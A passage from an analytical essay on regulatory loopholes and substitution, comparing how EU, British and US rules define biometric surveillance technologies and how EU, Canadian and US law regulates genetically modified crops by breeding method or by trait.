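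### What the AI Act counts as biometric

The EU's AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) explains that the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 bans the practices at the unacceptable level. High-risk systems stay legal, but their makers and users have duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

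Three definitions in Article 3 largely determine how far the biometric bans reach:

- **Biometric data** are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprints.
- A **remote biometric identification system** is an AI system for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.
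- An **emotion recognition system** is an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. It covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, a condition the AI Act leaves out. Under the AI Act, a camera that measures how deeply an employee frowns can therefore produce biometric data even if it cannot identify the employee.

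The definition of remote identification is the most functional of the three. In the AI Act's preamble, legislators wrote that it should be "defined functionally", regardless of the technology or type of biometric data a system uses. Their examples of traits include body shape, voice, gait, posture, heart rate, odour and typing rhythm. The Act applies the same rule to face matching and gait matching, whereas San Francisco banned face matching and required approval for gait matching.

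The EU also avoided the problem San Francisco had with phones. Unlocking a phone with a face is verification, a one-to-one check that people are who they claim to be, and the preamble excludes verification from biometric identification.

However, the definition classifies systems by function only within biometrics. It requires biometric data and a reference database, and a search for a red jacket may involve neither. A jacket is not a characteristic of a person's body or behaviour. Attribute search, the method behind Veritone's Track, compares figures in the footage with one another, so it does not need a database of known people.

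A vendor could not be sure that this exemption applies, though. Software that converts an image of a whole person into a list of numbers may record build and posture as well as clothing, and those numbers could well count as biometric data. The dispute would then be about whether the software uses a reference database. An officer who loads a still of one suspect and has the software compare every passer-by with it has arguably created a reference database with a single entry.

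### Four bans and their conditions

Article 5 contains four bans that deal directly with biometrics or emotions. Each combines a functional element with conditions that narrow it.

| Ban | Functional element | Technical or conditional elements |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces | Building or expanding a database for recognizing people | Facial images only; untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV; an AI system does it |
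| Inferring emotions | Working out what someone feels | Workplaces and education only; exception for medical or safety reasons |
| Sensitive categorization | Deducing race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | From biometric data only; exceptions for some labelling, filtering and police work |
| Live remote identification | Identifying people at a distance by any biometric trait | "Real-time" use only; physical public places; law enforcement; three exceptions |

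The ban on live identification has substantial exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed their own law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must authorize each operation. In urgent cases the police may start without authorization, but they must request it within 24 hours.

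The scraping ban is the closest of the four to San Francisco's wording because it covers only faces. A company could collect millions of voice samples from online videos and build a voice recognition database without breaking the ban. Legislators were probably responding to Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of billions of faces from photographs on the web. The ban is easy to understand because they described a practice they knew about, but it leaves later versions of that practice to other laws.

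In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Italian, French and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million under the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice outside the Article 5 bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. A company that scraped voice recordings would need a lawful basis for processing the voices of people who had never heard of it.

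Much of attribute search falls outside the categorization ban, because hair, height and gender are not on the ban's list of sensitive characteristics. Race is on the list, but the exceptions for filtering lawfully acquired images and for police categorization might permit a search of stored footage by skin tone. It is unclear whether they would cover an American-style search for a "white woman" in a grey shirt.

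The Article 5 bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In 2026, legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package, which left the four biometric bans in force and added a ban concerning sexual deepfakes. The package also postponed the start of duties on high-risk systems, including systems for remote identification and emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

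### Gait, typing and text

On 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets them, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as an overview of practices that threaten European values and fundamental rights. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them on any of the cases below.

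Gait is the easiest case. The ban applies to it just as it does to faces if police compare the walks of people crossing a square, in real time, with stored recordings of known people's walks. The ban doesn't cover software that only counts pedestrians or detects that someone has collapsed, because it doesn't identify anyone.

The result changes if the police use gait to guess what someone intends to do. Inferring intentions from the way a person moves is emotion recognition under the Act's definition, but the ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education. A police force may therefore use such a system on the street, subject to the high-risk rules. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards too, but gave this up in negotiations with the member states. The preamble's justification for the narrower ban is the imbalance of power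 between employers and workers. This seems a weak reason for leaving out the police, who have considerable power over the people they stop.

Typing rhythm, meaning how long someone holds each key and pauses between keys, also counts as a behavioural characteristic. The Commission's guidelines treat an employer's system for inferring emotions from keystrokes as banned. But the same rhythm could help police identify the anonymous author of posts on a web forum, and the ban on live identification does not cover that use because it applies only to physical places. The preamble expressly excludes online spaces. Legislators wanted to keep people from feeling watched in the street and staying away from demonstrations, and were not trying to address the similar fear an anonymous writer might have.

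Under the Commission's reading of the ban, the clearest substitute is text analysis. A call centre that wants to know which of its staff are losing their temper cannot use software that infers anger from the pitch and speed of their voices. It could instead transcribe the calls automatically and have a language model look for irritation in the words. The guidelines treat emotion inferred from written text alone as outside the ban, because text is not biometric data.

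The transcript loses things like a sarcastic tone or a sigh, but it still records insults. A manager who wants a weekly list of irritable employees would probably find it good enough. The two systems affect the employee in much the same way, since either can lead to an awkward meeting about attitude.

There are reasonable grounds for leaving text out of the ban. The preamble raises doubts about whether software can reliably read emotions from the body, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply less directly to text, where a person may have written "I am furious". A ban that covered text could also catch ordinary tools for sorting complaints or checking the tone of an email. But the preamble also raises concerns about employers' power over workers, which is the same whether the software analyses a voice or a transcript.

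The ban can also be read more broadly. Article 5 refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, and that clause does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit to biometric data from the preamble and from the definition of an emotion recognition system, a term the ban does not use. A worker's lawyer could argue that legislators used different words because they meant something wider. The Commission's answer is that the Act should use one concept of emotion recognition throughout. This is probably the stronger argument, but an employer who relies on transcripts is taking some legal risk.

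### Live and recorded video

The live identification ban has another large gap, because it does not cover searches of recorded video. Legislators defined "real-time" in the Act to include limited short delays, so a force cannot avoid the ban by holding footage for thirty seconds before searching it. According to the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

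How well recorded search works as a substitute depends on what the police want. A match the next morning is nearly useless for arresting a fugitive before he leaves a railway station, so q in the simple model is close to zero. But if the police want to know who attended a demonstration, a match the next morning is as good as an immediate one, and q is close to one.

The preamble gives two reasons for treating live use as worse. The first is that it can make large numbers of people feel constantly watched, which may discourage them from assembling. This applies to recorded video as well. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities objected that identifying people after a political protest would also have a chilling effect, and called for a general ban on recognizing people's features in public places. The second reason is that the results of live use take effect at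 once, with little chance to check or correct them. This is a good reason, since an officer may stop an innocent person within seconds of a false match.

The different rules for live and recorded identification came more from politics than from logic. The European Parliament's 2023 position would have banned live remote identification in public and allowed searches of recorded video only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval. Member states wanted their police to keep more freedom to use both. The final Act allows live use in the excepted cases and classes searches of recorded video as high-risk.

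Article 26 also requires police who search recordings for a suspect or convicted person to request approval from a court or similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, which would rule out recording the name of every peaceful marcher.

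These safeguards belong to the high-risk rules, so they do not start until December 2027. Until then, the ban on live use is in force, but the Act's main controls on its closest substitute are not. A 2016 EU directive on police data fills part of the gap by allowing the use of biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary, although it leaves much of the detail to national law.

### Why the EU dropped its list of AI techniques

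These bans apply only to AI systems, so what they cover also depends on the definition of AI. Officers with an exceptional memory for faces can watch live video and pick out suspects without coming under the Act.

The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, defined AI by technique. It covered software developed with at least one of the approaches listed in an annex, Annex I, that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The annex had three entries:

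- Machine learning, including deep learning
- Approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods

The last entry made the definition too broad. A spreadsheet that fits a line through last year's sales figures uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction, so it would have counted as AI. So would plenty of other old and uncontroversial software, although most of it would have carried few duties because its uses were low-risk.

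The list could also have become too narrow as researchers invented new techniques. The proposal therefore let the Commission update the annex through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by legislators. This made the definition more flexible but less certain. A company's software could have come to count as AI without a new vote on the Act, although Parliament or the member states could have objected to the change.

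In December 2022 the member states proposed removing the annex and the power to update it. They wanted to distinguish AI more clearly from simpler software, so they dropped the statistical entry and wrote machine learning and logic-based approaches into the definition itself. The European Parliament preferred a definition close to the one used by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. This would make the law easier to align with rules elsewhere. The final text largely follows the OECD, defining AI by its capacity to infer from input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

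The change reduced the risk that a new technique would escape the Act, but it made the boundary less clear, because "infer" could describe almost any calculation. The Commission therefore issued guidelines in February 2025 that discuss which techniques count and exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction methods, among others. The guidelines in effect bring back a list of techniques, in a document that is easier to change and doesn't bind the courts. This is fairly close to the mixture Koops recommended, with an abstract rule in the legislation and concrete examples at a lower level. The Act itself still uses a technical measure, a threshold of training compute, for the most powerful general-purpose models.

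### Britain's three groups of technology

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not govern its police. They rely on common law powers, data protection law and human rights law. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. The ministry admitted that a resident of Croydon in south London would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local police policies to understand the basis for live face recognition on their high street.

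In the consultation, the Home Office sought rules that would give forces the confidence to use face recognition "at significantly greater scale" while reassuring the public. It did not propose a ban. Ten forces in England and Wales had already used the technology live, and police were running more than 25,000 searches a month on the national database, comparing pictures from crime scenes with those of people they had arrested.

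The Home Office asked whether the new law should extend beyond faces, and divided the candidates into three groups.

| Group | What the software does | Examples in the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Recognizes a person by a bodily or behavioural trait | Faces, fingerprints, DNA, voice, iris, way of walking |
| Inferential | Works out an emotion, action or condition from the body and its movements | Lying in a polygraph test, being injured, pacing at a suicide spot |
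| Object recognition | Finds clothing, belongings or vehicles | Hats, bags, cars, a suspect's jacket |

The British inferential group is wider than the AI Act's category of emotion recognition. EU legislators excluded physical states such as pain and tiredness, so software that detects an injured person on the ground would normally fall outside their definition, though it would fall within the British group. The Home Office's main example is a camera system that alerts the police when someone repeatedly paces at a known suicide spot. Few people would want to ban such a system, but they might want rules on its error rate and on who sees the alerts.

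The Home Office's example of object recognition was police searching hundreds of hours of recorded high street footage for a particular colour and style of jacket, to trace the route of someone wanted for a violent offence. American face recognition bans mostly do not cover this kind of clothing search. In its consultation, the Home Office recognized that such a search involves no biometric data but still asked whether the law should cover it.

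Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, complained that the scope was unclear and that the framework failed to mention gait analysis and iris recognition. The second complaint is mistaken, since the consultation mentions iris recognition and identifying people by the way they walk. The first is stronger, because the consultation relies heavily on examples and "similar technologies" could mean many things. The question on objects refers to things linked to an individual, and it is unclear whether that includes an abandoned suitcase in a station before anyone knows whose it is.

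Some ways of following people fit none of the three groups. Police could trace a person's route from phone signals, which are neither a bodily trait nor the recognition of an object on video. A law built strictly on the three groups would probably not cover this, though other laws may restrict it. The consultation excluded covert surveillance, which already has its own legislation.

### Switching under regulation

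Britain plans to regulate, which leaves a method available but makes it more burdensome to use. This creates different incentives from a ban, so different users switch to substitutes.

In the earlier detective example, face search has q = 0.9 and c = 10, and clothing search has q = 0.6 and c = 15. Suppose new approvals and paperwork raise the burden of a face search to c = 35 but don't affect clothing search. For a murder with V = 100, face search scores 90 − 35 = 55 and clothing search scores 60 − 15 = 45, so the detective keeps using face search. For a burglary with V = 50, face search scores 45 − 35 = 10 and clothing search scores 30 − 15 = 15, so the detective switches to clothing search.

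With these numbers, police switch to clothing search for cases worth between 25 and about 67. Under a ban, the murder detective switched as well. Regulating only face search therefore moves the middling cases to the unregulated method and keeps the most serious ones under the safeguards. A government might accept that if it thought clothing search was much less intrusive.

If the law adds the same 25 to clothing search, the score for the burglary falls to 30 − 40 = −10, and the detective goes back to searching by face. Equal paperwork would remove the reason to switch, but in some cases detectives would return to the method that worries the public most. A law could avoid this by basing the paperwork on how intrusive the search is, whichever trait the software uses, with lighter rules for an hour of footage from one shop than for a week of footage from a whole city.

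### How broad should the British law be?

The consultation's fourth question was whether the law should be flexible enough to include other types of technology in future. The alternative, as the Home Office put it, was "for Parliament to consider each new technology". In Britain such flexibility usually means a delegated power, in which an act lets a minister extend its scope by regulations that Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. The consultation did not specify who would decide which technologies to add, or how.

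The EU had considered the same device for Annex I and dropped it. The arguments are somewhat different in Britain because the planned law would grant powers as well as impose limits. If a minister adds clothing search, police may have to follow a code of practice for something they previously did with fewer rules, but they may also gain a clear legal basis for doing it much more often. A civil liberties group might welcome the first effect and oppose the second.

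JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed a technology-neutral law based on "purpose and function" rather than a list of technologies. It would cover tools that identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer information about people for law enforcement. The charity also wanted the law to bind other public bodies that do such work, including local councils and the tax and benefits authorities. The law would cover tracking people by their jackets or phone signals, and probably later techniques too, without a minister having to add them.

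The drawback of JUSTICE's broad definition is that it also covers much of ordinary police computing. A database that matches a suspect's name with old case files, for example, is a tool that matches people for law enforcement. The definition would therefore need exemptions or graded duties, which would bring back some of the detail that the broad wording avoids.

In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, proposed that Parliament set general rules, oversight and key safeguards in primary legislation and leave detailed rules to secondary instruments. This would make the law quicker to update, and the most important protections would not depend on a minister. It works only if Parliament puts enough into the main act, because an act that merely requires police to be proportionate would leave nearly all the real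 decisions to the secondary rules.

Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that has long opposed police face recognition, complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. The group argued for a framework that also covered other biometrics and inferential technology, and considered the matter urgent because the government planned many more deployments. A broad law appeals to opponents of face recognition because a narrow one would let police forces expand into methods that nobody had debated. But by arguing for a broad law, the group also risks helping to give those methods an official basis.

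The data protection regulator, the ICO, put more weight on existing law. In its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it supported responsible police use of biometrics and welcomed the promise of more clarity and certainty, but insisted that data protection law remain central. That law has an advantage over any list of technologies because it applies to information about identifiable people however the police obtain it. It can therefore cover a search for a jacket as soon as the footage relates to someone the police could identify.

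A general duty to process data fairly and only where necessary gives an officer little help in deciding whether to search a week of footage for a burglar's coat, and this weakness led to the consultation. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), agreed with the Home Office that the present framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The government and its critics were fairly close on this point and disagreed mostly about how much the new law should permit.

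### The response of November 2026

The Home Office had planned to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks but took almost nine months from its close. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told a parliamentary committee that many respondents wanted a framework that could keep up with changing technology. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of the public.

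In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promised legislation covering law enforcement and other public bodies. The legislation would create specific powers and duties and a single independent oversight body. Unlike San Francisco's ban, it had the stated aim, among others, of helping the police adopt "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies".

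The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gave more detail on the safeguards. Police would have to use face recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, where officers believe wanted people could be present. Any technology used by law enforcement would need independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that failed to comply from using the technology. The government would also write one code of practice for the police and another for businesses, such as shops that look for known thieves. At the same time, it was spending £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped for live face recognition.

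These commitments will bring the biometric group under the law but are less clear about the other two groups. "Similar technologies" and "overt surveillance technologies" are broad enough to include software that looks for a jacket or a person in distress, and the watchdog is to oversee both current and future technologies. But the government's headline commitments do not expressly place inferential or object recognition tools under the new powers and duties. If the bill leaves out object recognition, police will have the same reason to switch to it as the burglary detective in the example.

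The position on adding technologies is only slightly clearer. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises on police use of these systems. In February, his *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026) called the reform a once-in-a-generation opportunity. On 17 November, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), he welcomed the government's commitment to cover unforeseen developments and called it "essential" that Parliament be able to add other technologies later.

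This suggests that Parliament will keep some role, but that role could be either a full debate on a new act or a short vote on a minister's regulations. A short vote would give members much less chance to change the terms on which police use a new tool.

Webster also listed questions the government had left open: which safeguards would go into the act and which into the code of practice, how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would judge whether a particular application was effective and acceptable. The last question may matter more than the definition, because a broad law could cover clothing search and still do little to restrain it if the police themselves judge whether each use is acceptable.

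When Webster wrote, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on 25 November that members of Parliament would examine how police forces adopt new technologies and whether these bring the promised benefits. Until a new law takes effect, a British force can search recorded footage for a jacket under the same mix of common law powers and data protection rules that it uses for faces.

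## Genetically modified crops: rules based on method or on trait

Regulators can base rules for genetically modified crops on the method used or on the resulting trait. The European Union mostly regulates according to how a breeder altered the plant's DNA, and Canada according to whether the plant has a new trait. In the best-known American case, the Department of Agriculture based its decision on whether the plant contained anything from an organism that harms plants.

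These rules all require authorisation rather than imposing an absolute ban. A company may sell a regulated crop once officials approve it, so the regulated method remains available but is more burdensome to use, as under Britain's plans for face recognition.

### Three ways to make a herbicide-tolerant crop

In transgenic modification, a breeder inserts a gene from a species the plant could not cross with. The breeder can deliver the gene with Agrobacterium, a soil bacterium that naturally puts some of its own DNA into plants, or with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells.

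In mutagenesis, a breeder soaks seeds in a chemical or exposes them to X-rays or gamma rays, which causes random changes throughout the genome. The breeder then grows thousands of plants and keeps the few that are useful. This method adds no DNA, but the selected plants carry other changes that the breeder may never identify.

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a particular DNA sequence, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, often losing or altering a few DNA letters. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the method, has compared it to a surgical scalpel (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

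Breeders can produce herbicide tolerance in any of these ways because many weedkillers work by blocking a single enzyme. Glyphosate blocks one that plants need to make certain amino acids, and most glyphosate-tolerant crops carry a bacterial version that still works after spraying. The imidazolinones, another family of weedkillers, block a different enzyme, and changing one letter of its gene can be enough to protect the plant. Breeders can make that change deliberately with an editing tool or get it by chance with a chemical that causes random mutations. Either way, the farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

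Other traits are harder to produce by mutagenesis. Random mutation rarely gives useful tolerance to glyphosate, and it has almost no chance of producing the insect-killing proteins that some transgenic maize makes using a bacterial gene. A company that switches from transgenic methods to mutagenesis can therefore keep much of the weed control but almost none of the built-in insecticide.

### The EU's directive and the 2018 ruling

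Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. The definition therefore depends on the technique used to make the change. An annex exempts organisms made by mutagenesis. Legislators explained in the preamble that they meant to exclude techniques with a long safety record.

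A company with a non-exempt GMO must get authorisation after a risk assessment, and then follow rules on labelling, tracing and monitoring. In 2026, for example, the European Commission renewed authorisation for products from the GM maize NK603 × T25 after the EU's food safety agency found no evidence of new hazards, according to a European Parliament summary.

Growing a GM crop in the EU is harder than importing one. Since 2015, a member state has been able to seek a ban on growing a GM crop in its territory without giving a specific reason, as long as the company holding the authorisation does not object. Under such a ban, Italian authorities ordered one farmer to destroy his plants and fined him €50,000. The EU's Court of Justice found the procedure behind the ban lawful.

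The exemption for mutagenesis reached the same court after Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged France's version of it. They argued that breeders were using newer forms of mutagenesis to make herbicide-tolerant crops, and that these were as risky as transgenic ones. In case C-528/16, the court held that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, but that the exemption covers only techniques that breeders have conventionally used and that have a long safety record (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). Gene-edited plants therefore needed authorisation.

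The judges reasoned that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties far faster than older mutagenesis techniques. Exempting them from the directive, in the judges' view, would have undermined its aim of protecting health and the environment. This reasoning closed off gene editing as a substitute for transgenic methods. But part of it applies equally to older mutagenesis, which can also make a crop herbicide-tolerant. The safety record of the older techniques is a reason to treat them differently, but it covers only past varieties, and a new variety made with gamma rays will have no record of its own.

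The judgment dismayed many scientists. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told Nature (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018). He wondered whether he had to remove the cabbage.

The scope of the exemption remained in dispute. French judges decided in 2020 that random mutagenesis of plant cells in a laboratory dish was too new to be exempt. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that an established technique did not fall under the directive merely because it was used on cells in a dish rather than on whole plants.

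### Canada's novel traits

Canada uses an output-based definition, meaning that its rule depends on the resulting plant. A breeder needs authorisation from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency to release a "plant with novel traits", which is roughly a plant with a trait that is new to its species as cultivated in Canada and that could affect the environment. Health Canada, the health ministry, reviews novel foods separately.

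In 1995 Canadian officials approved two herbicide-tolerant kinds of canola, a type of oilseed rape. Monsanto had inserted genes to make one tolerate glyphosate, and Pioneer Hi-Bred had used a chemical mutagen to make the other tolerate imidazolinones. Both went through an environmental assessment because the trait was new. Under the EU's rules, only the Monsanto plant would have needed one.

The Canadian rule needed no amendment to cover gene editing, but breeders found it hard to predict when the rule would apply. A breeder whose wheat survives drought slightly better than existing varieties has to judge whether that is a novel trait or a good example of an old one. In 2022 and 2023, Canadian agencies issued guidance clarifying that gene editing does not by itself make a plant novel. Health Canada's approach still depends partly on method, however, because foreign DNA in a plant remains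 a reason for it to review the food.

### Did European law push breeders towards mutagenesis?

Wang and colleagues, like Burk, treat the EU's GMO law as a case of perverse innovation, in which seed producers responded by switching from inserting genes to mutagenesis.

Breeders were using mutagenesis before the EU regulated GM crops, so those rules cannot fully explain its use. The American geneticist Lewis Stadler was using X-rays to cause mutations in barley in the late 1920s. Golden Promise, a barley developed with gamma rays, was popular with brewers and distillers well before the EU passed its first GMO directive in 1990. The first GM food crop to reach American shops, a tomato, went on sale in 1994. Legislators exempted mutagenesis largely because breeders were already using it, so its wide use helped shape the law at least as much as the law encouraged its use.

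A weaker claim could still be true, that the law led breeders to use mutagenesis more than they otherwise would have, or for different traits. Suppose a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape is worth V = 100 to a company, and each version's score is qV minus its cost. The transgenic version has q = 0.9 and costs 20 to develop, while the mutagenic version has q = 0.7 and costs 25. Without regulation, the transgenic plant scores 90 − 20 = 70 and the mutagenic one 70 − 25 = 45. If the EU's process adds 40 to the cost of the transgenic plant alone, its score falls to 30 and the company chooses mutagenesis. If Canada's process adds 10 to the cost of both, the scores are 60 and 35 and the company stays with the transgenic plant.

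If the EU's law strongly encouraged breeders to use mutagenesis, those working mainly for Canada should have been less interested in the method. Yet Pioneer used it for canola that needed a Canadian assessment anyway, which suggests that it had other advantages. This single case is weak evidence, because Canadian farmers export much of their canola and a company might choose mutagenesis to keep foreign markets open.

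Wheat is a better example for Wang and colleagues. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a glyphosate-tolerant wheat, partly because foreign buyers did not want it, while North American farmers could already get imidazolinone-tolerant wheat that breeders had made by mutagenesis. But the buyers' reluctance might have led Monsanto to shelve its wheat even without any European law, and the substitute was on sale before it did so. Separating these causes would require counts of new herbicide-tolerant varieties by method, in Europe and in Canada, before and after 1990.

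Wang and colleagues also point out that mutagenic crops may be as risky as GM crops, or riskier. If random mutation can produce the same trait along with many unknown changes, then exempting it makes the law too narrow, even if breeders would have used the method anyway.

### Scotts's bluegrass

An American lawn grass gives clearer evidence that a developer can get a regulated trait by an unregulated route. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, had authority over biotech plants largely because it controls plant pests such as bacteria, fungi and insects. Voosen (2011), in *In Major Shift, USDA Clears Way for Modified Bluegrass*, explains that this authority had covered nearly every biotech plant in the country because companies had made most of them with genes or tools from microbes. For example, a crop made with a disabled form of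 Agrobacterium, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, came under the rules even if the crop itself was no more of a pest than any other.

Scotts, a lawn care company, took one glyphosate-tolerant grass through this system. It developed the grass, a creeping bentgrass for golf courses, with Monsanto. The companies' petition had to include data showing that the grass posed no plant pest risk. APHIS deregulated it in January 2017, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts’ and Monsanto’s glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017) reported. By then the grass had been growing wild in Oregon for more than a decade, after pollen and seed escaped from field plots.

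Scotts's Kentucky bluegrass tolerated the same herbicide but contained no microbial material. Its tolerance gene came from thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, according to ISAAA's *Kentucky Bluegrass* (2011). Voosen adds that other genetic material came from maize and rice, and that Scotts inserted the DNA with a gene gun. The company wrote to the department in September 2010 to confirm that the grass was not covered.

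In July 2011 the agency agreed, saying it had no reason to believe the bluegrass was a plant pest (APHIS, 2011). It separately decided not to regulate the grass as a noxious weed. Scotts then wrote about a second glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass, made the same way, and planned to start field trials around May 2012. Michael Gregoire, a deputy administrator at APHIS, confirmed that the agency would not regulate this one either, but noted that other agencies' rules might still apply.

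For someone with a weedy lawn, the residual function was close to 100%, because they could spray the bluegrass with glyphosate just as they could the bentgrass. Scotts's letters show how the company avoided the rule but not why it chose that route. Scotts used a plant gene even though a bacterial one already worked in many crops. That looks like a deliberate way around the plant pest rule, though the company may also have wanted to avoid someone else's patents. Nobody at Scotts appears to have said anything as direct as the Veritone executive's remark about not being allowed to track faces.

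The Hagstrom Report's *UCS concerned with APHIS decisions on GE bluegrass* quotes Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, who objected that a plant with no potential to be a pest could now "escape regulation entirely". Her complaint is fair if the purpose of regulation was to examine engineered plants in general. Bluegrass comes back every year and its pollen travels on the wind, so a tolerant form could become hard to remove where it isn't wanted, whatever species the gene came from. But Congress had given APHIS power over pests and weeds, and the agency could reasonably reply that this grass was not a pest.

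In 2020, the US Department of Agriculture issued new rules that gave more weight to an engineered plant's traits. A federal court struck them down in December 2024, which brought back the older approach.

### The EU's rules of 2026

The EU has changed its approach, but only for some gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one the plant can cross with. Plants with genes from species they cannot cross with stay under the old rules.

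Category 1 plants are those that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from GMO law once officials have verified their status. All others are category 2 and still need authorisation. To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet these criteria of equivalence:

- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters at a time, or delete any number. No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such changes.
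- Cisgenesis may insert or swap in an unbroken stretch of DNA from the breeding pool, or move or flip the plant's own DNA. The result must either leave the plant's genes uninterrupted or match a combination that already exists in the pool.
- The plant may have at most 20 changes in total for each basic set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets and barley has two, so wheat may have three times as many changes.

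A plant that meets all of these still falls into category 2 if the breeder intended the changes to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

The limits on the size and number of changes are proxies for what conventional breeding could produce, and they are a poor guide to what a change does. Changing one DNA letter can make a crop survive a weedkiller, while deleting thousands may have no visible effect. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), from a group critical of genetic engineering, called the threshold of 20 arbitrary and cited estimates that over 90% of these plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, argue that the criteria are inadequate by themselves. Legislators acknowledged this limit in the preamble,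 which describes verification as a technical step with no risk assessment. They assumed that a plant that conventional breeding could have produced is about as risky as a conventional plant.

The exclusion of two traits partly makes up for this, because it depends on what the plant does. Legislators excluded herbicide tolerance because careless use of tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more. They added that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique", but the exclusion applies only to plants made with the new techniques. A breeder who makes wheat tolerate a herbicide by editing one letter of its DNA will therefore need authorisation, but not one who produces the same change with a chemical.

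Crossing plants seems to be another way around the exclusion. The offspring of a category 1 plant and a conventionally bred one stay in category 1, and older mutagenesis counts as conventional breeding under the regulation. A company could therefore edit a wheat variety to resist disease, cross it with a chemically mutated variety that tolerates a herbicide, and sell offspring with both traits without GMO authorisation.

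The table compares how each system treats a herbicide-tolerant crop when the trait is new to that crop.

| How the breeder made it | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada | APHIS in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals or radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Assessed | Not covered |
| Editing one DNA letter | GMO rules | Category 2 | Assessed | Not covered if free of plant pest material |
| Inserting genes from unrelated plants with a gene gun | GMO rules | GMO rules | Assessed | Not covered if free of plant pest material |
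| Inserting genes with Agrobacterium | GMO rules | GMO rules, unless cisgenic | Assessed | Covered |

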